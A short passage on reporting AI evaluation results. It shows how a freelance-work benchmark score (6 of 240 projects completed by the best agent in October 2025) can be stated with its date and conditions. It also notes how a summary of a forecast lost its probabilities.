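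An evaluator can't stop people from quoting an old score, but can write the sentence so that its age and conditions travel with it. A weak version of the RLI's first result would be:

*AI agents cannot do freelance work and fail 97.5% of the time.*

A better one would be:

*In October 2025, the best agent we tested completed 6 of 240 freelance projects to a standard that a reasonable client would accept, working alone and with a limit of $30 per project.*

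The weak version generalizes one result to all agents at any time. It also leaves out how the agents worked and what counted as failure, so a reader can't tell whether a larger budget or some human help might have changed the result. The better version remains true after new models come out. Any prediction about what happens next belongs in a separate sentence with a date and a probability.

Summaries of forecasts also leave out their conditions. Hong and colleagues summarize Ho's article as saying that AI failed all his tasks but that he forecast this would no longer be the case by the end of the decade. A reader could take that as a prediction that AI will do all three tasks by then. Ho gave only even odds that AI would do each task by a given date, the latest in early 2029.
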